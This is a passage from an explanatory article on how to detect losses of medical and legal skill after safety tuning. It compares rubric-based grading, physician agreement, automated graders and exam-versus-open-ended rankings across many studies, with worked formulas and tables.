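HealthBench labels each criterion with one of five qualities, which The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists as communication quality, instruction following, accuracy, contextual understanding and completeness. The developer also needs to sort criteria by subject, because the dosing advice and the emergency advice could both count as completeness.

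*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI-written search summaries on HealthBench questions. In one analysis, it removed HealthBench's emergency-referral criterion and every accuracy or completeness criterion that contained phrases such as "see a doctor" or "call 911" from both the points earned and the points available. Applying the same filter before and after safety tuning would show how much of any change in score came from advice to seek care. A keyword search will miss some criteria and catch others by mistake, so a physician should check the list.

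### How far experts agree

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench's physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases they marked. The rate was 25.8% for criteria on emergency referrals and 30.0% for criteria on asking for missing context.

Differences in how harshly physicians mark explain little of the disagreement. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed more often when the question was ambiguous or lacked information (28.0%) than when the medicine itself was uncertain (13.4%). The second rate was almost the same as for questions with no uncertainty. Clearer questions should therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

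*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, shows what such disagreement does to a score. Two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of criteria. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa was 0.512, with chance agreement of about 50%. When the verdicts were added up, the two physicians' scores for the same answer differed by 23.5 percentage points on average.

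This noise shrinks slowly as the number of answers grows. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, an average difference of 23.5 points implies that each physician's score has a standard error of about 21 points. For 50 letters marked once before and once after tuning, the change in the average score then has a standard error of about four points. The ten-point loss of the invented clinical model described earlier would probably be distinguishable from the noise, but a five-point loss would not. Because so little of the disagreement comes from harsh or lenient physicians, having the same physician mark both versions would help less than adding letters or having several physicians mark each one.

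### How far automated graders match experts

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compares automated graders with physicians in detail, using much shorter answers than HealthBench does. Five language models each answered 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians and nine automated graders then marked the answers as correct or incorrect, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise. The resulting test is called MedQADE.

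All ten physicians marked a core set of 200 questions. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, the average kappa was 0.709. The best automated grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten, while the weakest, Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.327. A strong grader can come close to an individual physician on this task, but a developer can't assume that every model will grade this well.

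Five of the nine automated graders had written some of the answers they marked. Four of them marked their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than graders from other model families did, while the fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own about four points less favourably. Physicians abstained more on harder questions, with the median rate rising from 2.7% to 13.7%. Seven of the nine automated graders abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers overall, and the two that best matched the physicians never abstained.

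A grader's constant bias towards one model family would cancel out when a developer compares two versions of the same specialist. It might not cancel if the developer used a model from the grader's family to write the safety-training examples, because training on them could make the specialist's answers sound more like the grader's.

MedQADE marks short answers against a key, so its results may not carry over to a long reply to a worried relative. HealthBench's own check uses full replies but covers only the consensus criteria. Of the 41,180 criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied, 85% were specific to one conversation and so fell outside that check. This gap may matter because a grader tested in *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma-4-31B, matched physicians on the consensus criteria about as well as they matched each other (macro-F1 of 0.698 against 0.672), but was more lenient than GPT-4.1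 on the conversation-specific criteria.

Graders can apply different standards and still rank models similarly. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A small grader they trained on physicians' verdicts put four of the same models in its top five. Because standards differ, a developer should never compare a "before" score from one grader with an "after" score from another.

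### Does the grader need to know the field?

Kocaman objects that automated grading is circular. A grader needs expertise to judge a specialist's answer, and if a model has that expertise, the developer might as well use that model for the specialist's job.

A detailed rubric weakens this objection because it supplies much of the expertise. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, gave three graders pairs of medical answers, one correct and one containing a plausible falsehood. The graders varied widely in how well they told the answers apart when they used a generic rubric, which listed qualities such as factual accuracy, but they varied less when the rubric included the relevant facts. Zheng and colleagues' trained grader, with only 8 billion parameters, matched physicians better than GPT-5.1 did, with an average macro-F1 of 0.826 against 0.759.

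The grader still has to rely on its own knowledge for anything the rubric leaves out. Farrow and colleagues tested how much this matters by having a model insert one error into an otherwise unchanged medical answer. They used 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and omitted steps. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs from HealthBench, and 80.3% of their reviews judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. An automated grader then scored the original and altered answers separately on the same rubric. Farrow and colleagues summarised the results as:

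*discrimination = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + half the share of ties*

A perfect rubric would score 1, and chance would score 0.5. HealthBench's rubrics scored 0.599, and HealthBench Professional's were close to chance. Ties were the most common result on both tests. Two other graders also produced mostly ties on HealthBench, which suggests that the rubrics are the main problem. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the clinicians agreed that such errors matter.

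The errors were artificial, and the model may have inserted some that real specialists rarely make. The result is still worrying for anyone looking for a skill regression. The ramipril rubric above happens to include a criterion about the dose. Without it, 15 positive points would remain, and the same change in the answer would raise the score from 60% (9/15) to 93% (14/15).

### Who should write the criteria?

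Expert-written rubrics are expensive, so some developers have models write rubrics instead. Farrow and colleagues cite earlier work that found expert-written rubrics tend to be of higher quality and closer to human preferences. They also cite a study that found model-written rubrics broad but imprecise, and human-written ones reliable but rigid.

*GAPS* (2025) argues for automation and generates its rubrics from clinical guidelines. It objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted their criteria without giving a clear reason or a link to medical evidence. The objection seems stronger for the weights than for the criteria. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, used a language model, with manual checks, to compare the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional with guidelines. Guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted only 28.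 The comparison didn't cover the weights, such as whether an answer should lose five points or two for a missing dose.

Having a model write the rubrics doesn't remove the blind spots either. Farrow and colleagues repeated their experiment on LiveMedBench, where a model generates rubrics from reference answers, and the errors that were hard to detect were largely the same as on HealthBench. Whether a person or a model writes a rubric, it can list only errors that were foreseen.

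Adding a criterion for each kind of error helped in some cases, but the grader then often flagged genuine studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. Farrow and colleagues also had a model check each claim in an answer against search results. In pairs the rubric had scored as ties, this check caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, some of which may have contained real errors. For a safety-tuned model, a practitioner could take the more modest step of reading a sample of paired answers and looking for changes the rubric does not cover.

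### Longer answers and other corrections

A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. To correct for this, OpenAI ran several models at different levels of verbosity and estimated how much the score rises with length. The adjustment for HealthBench, in points out of 100, is:

*adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500*

For HealthBench Professional, the penalty is 1.47 points per 500 characters. The correction can reverse a ranking. Of five OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw HealthBench score, 64.2, but the lowest adjusted score, 50.9, because its answers averaged 4,222 characters. GPT-5's answers averaged 2,904 characters, and its score fell from 63.1 to 57.7.

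Length adjustment is useful when safety tuning adds paragraphs of warnings, but it can hide a loss. Suppose tuning removes 500 characters of dosing and follow-up advice from the average answer, and the raw score falls by three points. The adjustment adds back 2.99 points, so the adjusted score barely changes. A developer should report the raw score, the adjusted score and the average length together, as OpenAI does.

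Evaluators often use several graders to offset the quirks of any one of them. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's assistant scored 62.7% with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference larger than many of the skill changes that developers report after safety tuning. But averaging may not bring the result closer to physicians' judgments. In MedQADE, the best combination of five graders reached a kappa of 0.695, almost the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though Philipp and colleagues chose the combination using the same questions. A second grader from another model family is more useful for checking whether skill still appears to change in the same direction after training.

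Checking the grader against experts is slower but more informative. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians independently mark 159 answers and took the majority verdict as correct. It accepts the automated grader if the grader's macro-F1 is no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' own values, or if the confidence interval for the grader's macro-F1 includes the physicians' mean. The check used answers from a single model. A developer measuring skill regression should check the grader on answers from both before and after safety tuning, because a grader that is reliable on plain answers may be too generous or too harsh when the model adds warnings to the same advice.

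## Medical models compared on exams and on open-ended work

Some researchers compare finished medical models by asking the same questions with and without answer options. Others check whether the models that lead on exams also lead on open-ended tasks.

### The same cases without answer options

*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 diagnostic cases from five datasets. Each model received the clinical findings over several turns, always in the same order, and then either chose from a list of diagnoses or named one itself. Average accuracy was 76.9% with the list and 57.0% without it, and every model did worse without the list on all five datasets. The table combines the datasets, weighting each by its number of cases.

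| Model | Type | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | General | 94.2% | 75.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General | 86.7% | 58.3% |
| Med42-70B | Medical | 82.2% | 59.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | Medical | 79.4% | 64.8% |
| Med42-8B | Medical | 70.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 67.3% | 43.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Medical | 58.1% | 46.4% |

GPT-5-mini ranked first both with and without answer options, but the order of some lower-ranked models changed. GPT-OSS-20B beat MedGemma-27B by about seven points with options and trailed it by about six when the models had to name a diagnosis without them, so a hospital choosing between the two on exam accuracy would have picked the one that was worse at open-ended diagnosis.

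Removing the answer options lowered accuracy most in dermatology. On a set of 100 skin cases from public teaching materials, average accuracy fell from 79.7% to 44.3%, compared with a fall from 85.7% to 71.6% on questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The two Med42 models, which are specialized for medicine, lost 40 and 42 percentage points on the skin cases. On a second dermatology set, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 100% to 84.8%. Both dermatology sets come from CRAFT-MD, an earlier test built on simulated clinical conversations, which also found lower accuracy when models had to produce the diagnosis themselves.

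Without the list of options, these cases become short-answer questions graded against an answer key rather than judged by experts. As the grader, GPT-5-mini decided which of the original options, if any, matched the model's diagnosis. Two resident physicians reviewed 70 of its decisions and confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted, so true accuracy without options may be lower still. However, a clinically reasonable diagnosis that matched no option counted as wrong.

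Fang and colleagues also tested how models respond to disagreement, which an ordinary exam leaves out. After a model had given its diagnosis, they told it that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours believed a different, incorrect one. The model could change its answer, keep it or abstain. On the licensing-exam cases, presented without answer options, Med42-70B and GPT-OSS-20B had similar accuracy before the disagreement (56.4% and 58.3%) and after hearing the neighbours' view (55.2% and 52.7%). After hearing the clinicians' view, Med42-70B was right in 17.5% of cases and GPT-OSS-20B in 48.2%.

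On these cases, clinicians swayed all four medical models more, relative to neighbours, than they swayed the three general models. Medical training may have taught the models to defer to doctors, but the study has no matched versions from before and after that training, so other differences between the models could be responsible. A developer who wants to know whether safety tuning makes a model more deferential would have to test for it directly, because exams don't involve anyone disagreeing with the model.

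### When removing the options helps

Removing the answer options doesn't always lower a model's score. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) rewrote about 3,150 questions from three medical collections so that they could be answered without options, and tested 11 models on both versions. Large models did better with options; GPT-5-mini scored about 90% with them and 86% without. Small models often did better without them, including Med42-8B, which scored about 65% with options and 72% without. In *ROUNDS*, however, removing the options had lowered Med42-8B's accuracy by about 20 points.

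Differences in marking probably explain part of this reversal. When an answer matched none of the options, Cocchieri and colleagues had a second, stronger grader decide whether it was correct anyway, whereas Fang and colleagues gave no credit for such answers. A medical expert checked 200 of the second grader's decisions and judged about 81% fully correct. But at most 10% of the answers in each dataset went to this grader, so marking can't easily account for the whole difference. The cases also differed. *ROUNDS* tests only diagnosis and spreads the findings over a conversation, which small models may handle badly. The gap between exam and short-answer accuracy therefore depends partly on the test and isn't a fixed trait of a model.

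*ReMedQA* also measures how stable a model's knowledge is. Each question has seven versions: the original, one without options, and five with altered options. In the altered versions, for example, the labels are missing, or "None of the provided options" replaces the correct answer. The stricter measure is:

*reliable accuracy = questions answered correctly in all seven versions / all questions*

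GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% across the versions, but only 58.0% of its answers were right in all seven. The study includes three small medical models along with their general counterparts:

| General → medical model | Average accuracy | Reliable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B → Med42-8B | 55.1% → 58.0% | 8.9% → 12.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini → MediPhi | 57.1% → 54.9% | 14.8% → 11.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B → MedGemma-4B | 48.6% → 52.1% | 6.3% → 3.3% |

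Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that medical specialisation brings no gain in reliability, which fits two of the three pairs. The MedGemma pair is the most interesting for measuring skill, because the medical model was 3.5 points more accurate on average than the general one but got only about half as many questions right in every version. However, a single hard version can lower reliable accuracy, which counts only the questions a model gets right in every version. MedGemma-4B was right only 5.9% of the time when "None of the provided options" was the correct choice, and this alone kept its reliable accuracy below 6%.

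### Polish exams and six medical annotators

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) used about 38,000 questions from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. They altered 68% of the questions and tested 21 models, including seven medical ones. In some altered questions, the model had to list every true statement instead of choosing a ready-made combination such as "1 and 3". In others, the right option became "none of the answers is correct". The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28 points on the altered English questions and 31 on the Polish ones.

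Only MediPhi-Instruct gained, by 3.8 points on the Polish exams. Lasik and colleagues traced the gain to the model's tendency to choose "none of the answers is correct", which was the right answer in one group of altered questions. A harder exam format that removes one bias can therefore still raise a model's score because of a new one.

A third group of questions had no answer options. Qwen3.5-122B again came first, with 63.1%, but the order below it was different. Llama-3.3-70B scored 65.8% on the original exams and 45.5% without options, while the medical model Meditron3-70B scored 55.8% and 46.5%. The open questions were a selected subset, so the two sets of figures don't cover the same material, but Llama's ten-point exam lead clearly didn't predict a higher score on the open questions.

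Even the exam ranking depended on the prompt. With an earlier prompt that included a sample answer, Meditron3-70B scored 16.8% on the original exams. Its score rose to 55.8% when Lasik and colleagues simplified the instructions and, where possible, restricted the model's output to valid answers.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the open-ended answers, and six medical experts checked its grading. Each expert judged 200 answers from four models, with the reference answer for comparison. After the researchers removed unusable questions and one expert whose verdicts differed sharply from the rest, 743 judgments remained. Of these answers, the experts marked 220 correct and the automated grader marked 270 correct. Agreement between the grader and the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.649. Agreement among the five remaining experts was 0.921 on a small set of control questions.

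A senior physician then reviewed 74 of the disagreements. The experts tended to penalise errors that mattered clinically or linguistically, such as invented medical terms or a mistake in an unnecessary extra sentence. The grader relied more on overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors elsewhere in the reply. Even a short answer can therefore contain faults that a comparison with the reference answer doesn't capture. A safety-tuned model that starts adding doubtful statements could keep its score with this grader but lose marks from doctors.

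### Do exam rankings predict open-ended rankings?

A developer who only needs to choose among models can tolerate a drop in everyone's score, as long as the order stays the same. The usual measure of this is Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks:

*ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n × (n² − 1)]*

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In *ROUNDS*, the squared rank differences add up to 10, so ρ is 1 − 60/336, or 0.82. For the 21 models on the Polish exams, accuracy on the original exams correlates with accuracy on the open questions at about 0.86.

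A hospital-records test gives a similar figure. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *EHRNote-ChatQA*, built conversations about the discharge summaries of 967 patients, and 12 medical experts reviewed the questions and answers. Most of the study uses five-option questions. For 200 of the patients, 23 models also wrote free-text replies, which GPT-5.4 scored against the reference answers. On questions about the patients' care, the models' scores in the two formats had a rank correlation of 0.879 and a Pearson correlation of 0.948. Kim and colleagues reasonably conclude that multiple choice is a practical substitute for free-text replies when ranking models on this test. However, the answers are already in the notes, so the questions leave less room for judgment than a letter to a patient would.

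Agreement is weaker when the open-ended work is less like the exam. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 published clinical evaluations and compared them with the models' scores on standard tests. MedQA, which uses US licensing questions, predicted the clinical results best, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Its average correlation with other medical question sets was 0.81. MedQA scores predicted performance in diagnosis, treatment and clinical knowledge better than performance in communication with patients, overall management or extracting information from records.

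The correlation of 0.59 probably overstates how closely exam scores track clinical performance, because 66% of the "clinical" results were themselves multiple-choice scores and only 34% were human ratings. But it could also be too low, because the average evaluation covered only 3.6 models, and Kim and Yoon had to estimate about 42% of the medical test scores statistically because nobody had published them. Both would add noise, which tends to weaken a correlation.

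Among the strongest models, exam scores can be unrelated to performance on open-ended work. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 19 tests with checkable answers, mostly exam questions but also tasks such as medical calculations. They also gave a subset of the models open-ended tasks, which automated graders marked. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable tests and eighth of 12 on the open-ended ones. Baichuan M3, a medical model, rose from eighth to third.

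Eight of the top 12 models on the checkable tests also appear in the open-ended ranking, and the correlation between their ranks on the two is −0.14. Their average win rates on the checkable tests fell within a narrow band, from 0.587 to 0.663, so small differences could reorder them. Adding the four weaker models from the open-ended ranking widens the range of ability and raises the correlation to as much as 0.58. A wide range of ability probably also explains much of the high agreement in the other studies. In *EHRNote-ChatQA*, for example, multiple-choice accuracy ran from 43% to 98%.

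The graders could have affected the *Medmarks* ranking too. GPT-5 mini helped mark almost all the open-ended tasks, and two larger GPT models came first and second. But Gemini 3 Flash Preview also marked many of the tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview still didn't stay near the top.

The studies also disagree on whether medical training helps. Warner and colleagues found that it improved results on nearly all their tests, whereas in *EHRNote-ChatQA* both MedGemma models scored lower than their general-purpose counterparts. *Medmarks* excluded older medical models built on outdated base models, so its results may show what recent medical training can achieve rather than its usual effect.

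### Commercial clinical tools against general models

The sharpest dispute is over OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that many doctors already use. OpenEvidence answers clinical questions from the medical literature, and UpToDate Expert AI is built on a long-established clinical reference. They may not be specialist models in the strict sense, because both rely heavily on retrieved documents and both companies keep their architecture private, but they raise the same measurement problem.

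Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, tested two clinical tools and three general models on 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench prompts. GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench replies against the physicians' consensus criteria.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
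| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The exam and the open-ended test ranked the systems in almost the same order, apart from a swap at the bottom that is within the noise. But the exam scores showed little of how large the differences were. OpenEvidence trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.8 points on MedQA, which was not statistically significant, and by 13.4 points on HealthBench. The clinical tools did worse mainly on completeness, communication and awareness of context.

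*Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026. That version tested newer general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), as Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. Peer reviewers worried that general models had seen the public test questions in training, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real physician queries. Three physicians from a pool of 12 judged each response without knowing which system had written it. The general models did better on all three measures: MedQA, HealthBench and the physician queries.

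OpenEvidence called for the study's retraction, citing contaminated test questions and an undisclosed conflict of interest. Eric Oermann, one of the study's researchers, said the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required. UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard. Contamination is a serious problem for the MedQA and HealthBench results, but much less of one for new physician queries. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told Spichak that she found the physician queries its most compelling part, though she thought this kind of rating would favour more fluent and conversational models.

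A second study of real queries reached the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. They showed pairs of answers to 149 US physicians, matched to the questions by specialty, and summarised the choices for each system as:

*win difference = (wins − losses) / all comparisons, including ties*

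OpenEvidence had the highest win difference for accuracy, at +24.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at −1.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at −2.1% and GPT-5.5 at −21.1%. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, sources and ease of checking.

OpenEvidence, which had a stake in this result, supplied the questions and ran the survey, although the researchers are not affiliated with the company and agreed on the data collection plan with it. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation, and about half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. The lead persisted among physicians without accounts, but it was smaller.

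The two studies of physician queries differ in nearly every way that could affect their results. According to Feng and colleagues, the earlier study took its questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT and had 12 physicians from one institution score each answer separately. Doctors may ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence different kinds of questions, which would favour each tool on its own users' queries. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led on the 187 HealthBench questions that Feng and colleagues used, with a win difference of +14.1% for accuracy.

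On questions from the same collection, an automated grader with a rubric ranked OpenEvidence last, while physicians comparing answers ranked it first. The systems had changed between the two studies, so the grading methods may not fully explain the difference. Still, open-ended performance is evidently not a single quantity against which an exam can be checked, since two ways of judging open answers may disagree with each other more than one of them disagrees with MedQA.

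To test the effect of the judge more directly, Feng and colleagues had three language models judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. Averaged over the five criteria, agreement with the physicians was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. With only four systems to rank, swapping two of them changes tau a lot, and the language models usually agreed with the physicians on which system was best. Even so, a developer who replaces physicians with a language model could get a different ranking from the same answers.

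### Why a high correlation does not show that an exam detects a loss

Even if exam scores and expert ratings ranked models almost identically, a stable exam score after safety tuning would not show that a model had kept its professional skill. In the invented figures below, the expert score of the clinical model from earlier changes, while its exam accuracy and all the other models' scores stay the same.

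| Invented model | Exam accuracy | Expert score before tuning | Expert score after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Clinical | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| E | 90% | 80% | 80% |

The rank correlation between exam scores and expert judgments is 1 both before and after tuning, while the Pearson correlation falls from 0.985 to 0.967. The exam remains an excellent guide to which model is better, but its scores show none of the ten-point loss in one of the models.

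Across models, the relationship can be written as:

*expert score = a + b × exam accuracy + u*

Here *a* and *b* describe the line that best fits all the models, and *u* is how far one model's expert score lies above or below it. A high correlation means that *u* is small compared with the differences between models. It says nothing about whether tuning will change *u*. For a single model, the change is:

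*change in expert score = b × change in exam accuracy + change in u*

If tuning makes the clinical model leave out doses and follow-up times, the loss is entirely in *u* and the exam score does not change. The line in this example has a slope of 1, so a developer who used it to predict the effect of tuning would expect no change in the experts' ratings either.

Even a very high correlation leaves room for losses that matter. With a Pearson correlation *r*, the typical distance from the line is:

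*spread of u = spread of expert scores × √(1 − r²)*

In *EHRNote-ChatQA*, *r* was 0.948, so √(1 − *r*²) is about 0.32. Multiple-choice accuracy had a standard deviation of about 14 points across the models. If the free-text scores were spread equally widely, a typical model would lie about 4.5 points from the regression line. A model's free-text score could rise or fall by that much without making it stand out from the others.

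*EHRNote-ChatQA* also contains a real case of this kind, though both of its tests are multiple-choice and the training was medical, not safety tuning. Kim and colleagues ran 24 models on their multi-turn questions and on an older test of single questions about discharge summaries. MediPhi-Instruct, a medical model built on Phi-3.5-mini, scored 84.4% on the single questions, almost the same as Phi-3.5-mini's 84.3%. On the multi-turn questions, it scored 64.9%, compared with 72.1% for Phi-3.5-mini. A developer who had run only the older test would have missed this seven-point loss, even though the two tests rank the 24 models similarly, with a correlation of about 0.85.

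A low correlation across models between exam scores and scores on open-ended work doesn't prove that exams miss skill loss. The eight leading models in *Medmarks* may rank differently on the two kinds of test because some write fuller answers than others. If tuning removed much of one model's knowledge of pharmacology, its scores on both could still fall.

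## Legal and financial models compared on exams and on open-ended work

The main legal and financial tests don't ask models the same question with and without answer options, as some of the medical studies did. The legal evidence comes from exams that contain both kinds of question and from various open-ended problems. The financial evidence comes from tests that have little in common except their subject.

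### What a legal multiple-choice question leaves out

A bar-style multiple-choice question gives the relevant facts, points to the legal issue and lists the correct answer for the candidate to recognise. A practising lawyer has to find the issue in a client's story, apply statutes and cases to the facts, draft documents, and give advice even when facts are missing or the law is unsettled.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had legal and financial professionals write open-ended tasks, each with its own rubric. In one task, a client in New Hampshire used his phone to record a police officer who had searched his house without a warrant. The officer arrested the client while he was filming from his driveway, and he now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. His lawyer asks for the best strategy before trial. An invented multiple-choice version might read:

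*A man standing in his driveway, in public view, records a police officer on duty and faces a wiretapping charge. Which argument best supports dismissal? (A) Wiretapping laws cover only telephone calls. (B) People have a constitutional right to record police officers doing their job in public. (C) Homeowners may record anyone on their property. (D) Police officers can't be victims of wiretapping. Key: B*

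The table compares this question with eight of the criteria in the real rubric.

| Criterion | Points | Multiple-choice version |
|---|---|---|
| States the constitutional right to record police on duty in public | +10 | Tested |
| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, the leading federal appeals decision for the region | +10 | Not tested |
| Infers that a driveway is often open to public view | +7 | Given in the question |
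| Recognises that the state's supreme court requires a knowing intent to break the wiretapping law | +8 | Not tested |
| Argues that an indictment that doesn't allege this intent is insufficient | +9 | Not tested |
| Points out that the search may have been illegal | +6 | Not tested |
| Predicts that the court will probably dismiss the charge | +8 | Not tested |
| Suggests approaching the prosecutor before filing a motion | +3 | Not tested |

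The multiple-choice version tests ten of these 61 points. An examiner could write questions on the missing points, but the model would then see from each question that the point matters, and much of a lawyer's skill is noticing this without being prompted.

Suppose a model's answer earns 48 points, or 79%, by meeting every criterion except the citation and the approach to the prosecutor. Safety tuning then makes the model more cautious about advising on criminal strategy, and its answer omits the two points about intent and the prediction. Its score falls to 23, or 38%, but it would still choose B.

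### Law exams with both kinds of question

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) draws on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich. Its 2,841 open questions come with professors' model answers of about 250 words each. The exams had only 398 multiple-choice and 363 true-or-false questions, so the researchers split these into single statements and recombined them into 4,696 new questions. Each new question asks which of several statements are correct, with options such as "1 and 3".

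GPT-5 scored highest on both the open questions (70.2 out of 100) and the four-option questions (62.7% accuracy). Its higher score on the open questions doesn't show that they were easier, because only open answers can earn partial credit. The order of the models is more informative. The table shows seven of the 12 models that have scores on both the open questions and a harder, 16-option set.

| Model | Open questions (out of 100) | 16-option accuracy |
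|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 60.3 | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 56.5 | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.7 | 29.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 41.3 | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.3 | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 30.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 27.3 | 28.9% |

GPT-5-nano scored 14 points higher than Gemma-3-12B on the multiple-choice questions but 14 points lower on the open ones. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two formats is 0.71, a little lower than the 0.82 to 0.88 in the medical studies that tested similar material in both.

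The open and multiple-choice questions come from the same law school but cover different material. Private law makes up 43.5% of the open test questions and 11.5% of the multiple-choice questions, while Swiss law makes up 62.8% and 91.5%, respectively. Models did better in public law than in private law on the open questions, but the reverse was true on the 16-option multiple-choice questions. A developer looking for a model's weak subjects would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two formats.

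Fan and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the number of options. They gave seven models 385 questions, keeping the five statements in each question the same and offering 4, 8, 16 or 32 combinations of them as answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.6% with four options to 35.6% with 32, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 58.6% to 16.0%.

Less luck in guessing can't explain all of this. If models either knew an answer or guessed blindly, Gemini's scores would imply that it knew 58% of the answers when it had four options and only 34% when it had 32. A better explanation is elimination. With four options, a model that is sure about one or two statements can often rule out the wrong combinations. Five statements allow exactly 32 combinations, so a model that sees all of them has to judge every statement correctly. If it judges each one correctly with probability *p*, independently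 of the others, then:

*accuracy with 32 options = p⁵*

This gives a *p* of about 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69% for DeepSeek-V3. A small drop in *p* also causes a larger drop in accuracy, so a fall from 81% to 79% would lower accuracy by about four points. A developer who must rely on a multiple-choice exam could therefore make it more sensitive by offering every combination as an option. The ranking of models with 32 options was also closer to their ranking on the open questions (a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.75 for four options), although a comparison of only seven models is weak evidence.

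Three language models grade each open answer against the professor's, and the lowest score is the final grade. To check this method, three legal experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. Fan and colleagues then compared each expert's score and the automated grade with the average of the other two experts' scores. The automated grade was closer to that average than the expert's score was on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. This standard is fairly easy to meet, because the experts' scores for the same answer differed by almost two points on average.

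### Exam problems and requests for advice

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 473 requests for legal advice in China, mostly from real users, and 176 exam-style problems written by legal experts. Both sets are open-ended, so researchers can compare exam-style problems with practical ones without changing the answer format. Experts also wrote 12,337 criteria for these 649 tasks, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and the scoring formula is HealthBench's. The automated grader agreed with legal experts on about 79% of the criteria they both marked.

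Of the 18 models, 14 scored higher on the exam-style problems than on the requests for advice.

| Model | Type | Requests for advice | Exam-style problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | General | 72.8% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 70.1% | 66.7% |
| LegalOne-8B | Legal | 62.9% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 57.2% | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General | 56.0% | 71.0% |
| Farui-Plus | Legal | 15.6% | 24.0% |
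| SaulLM-54B | Legal | 9.1% | 8.7% |

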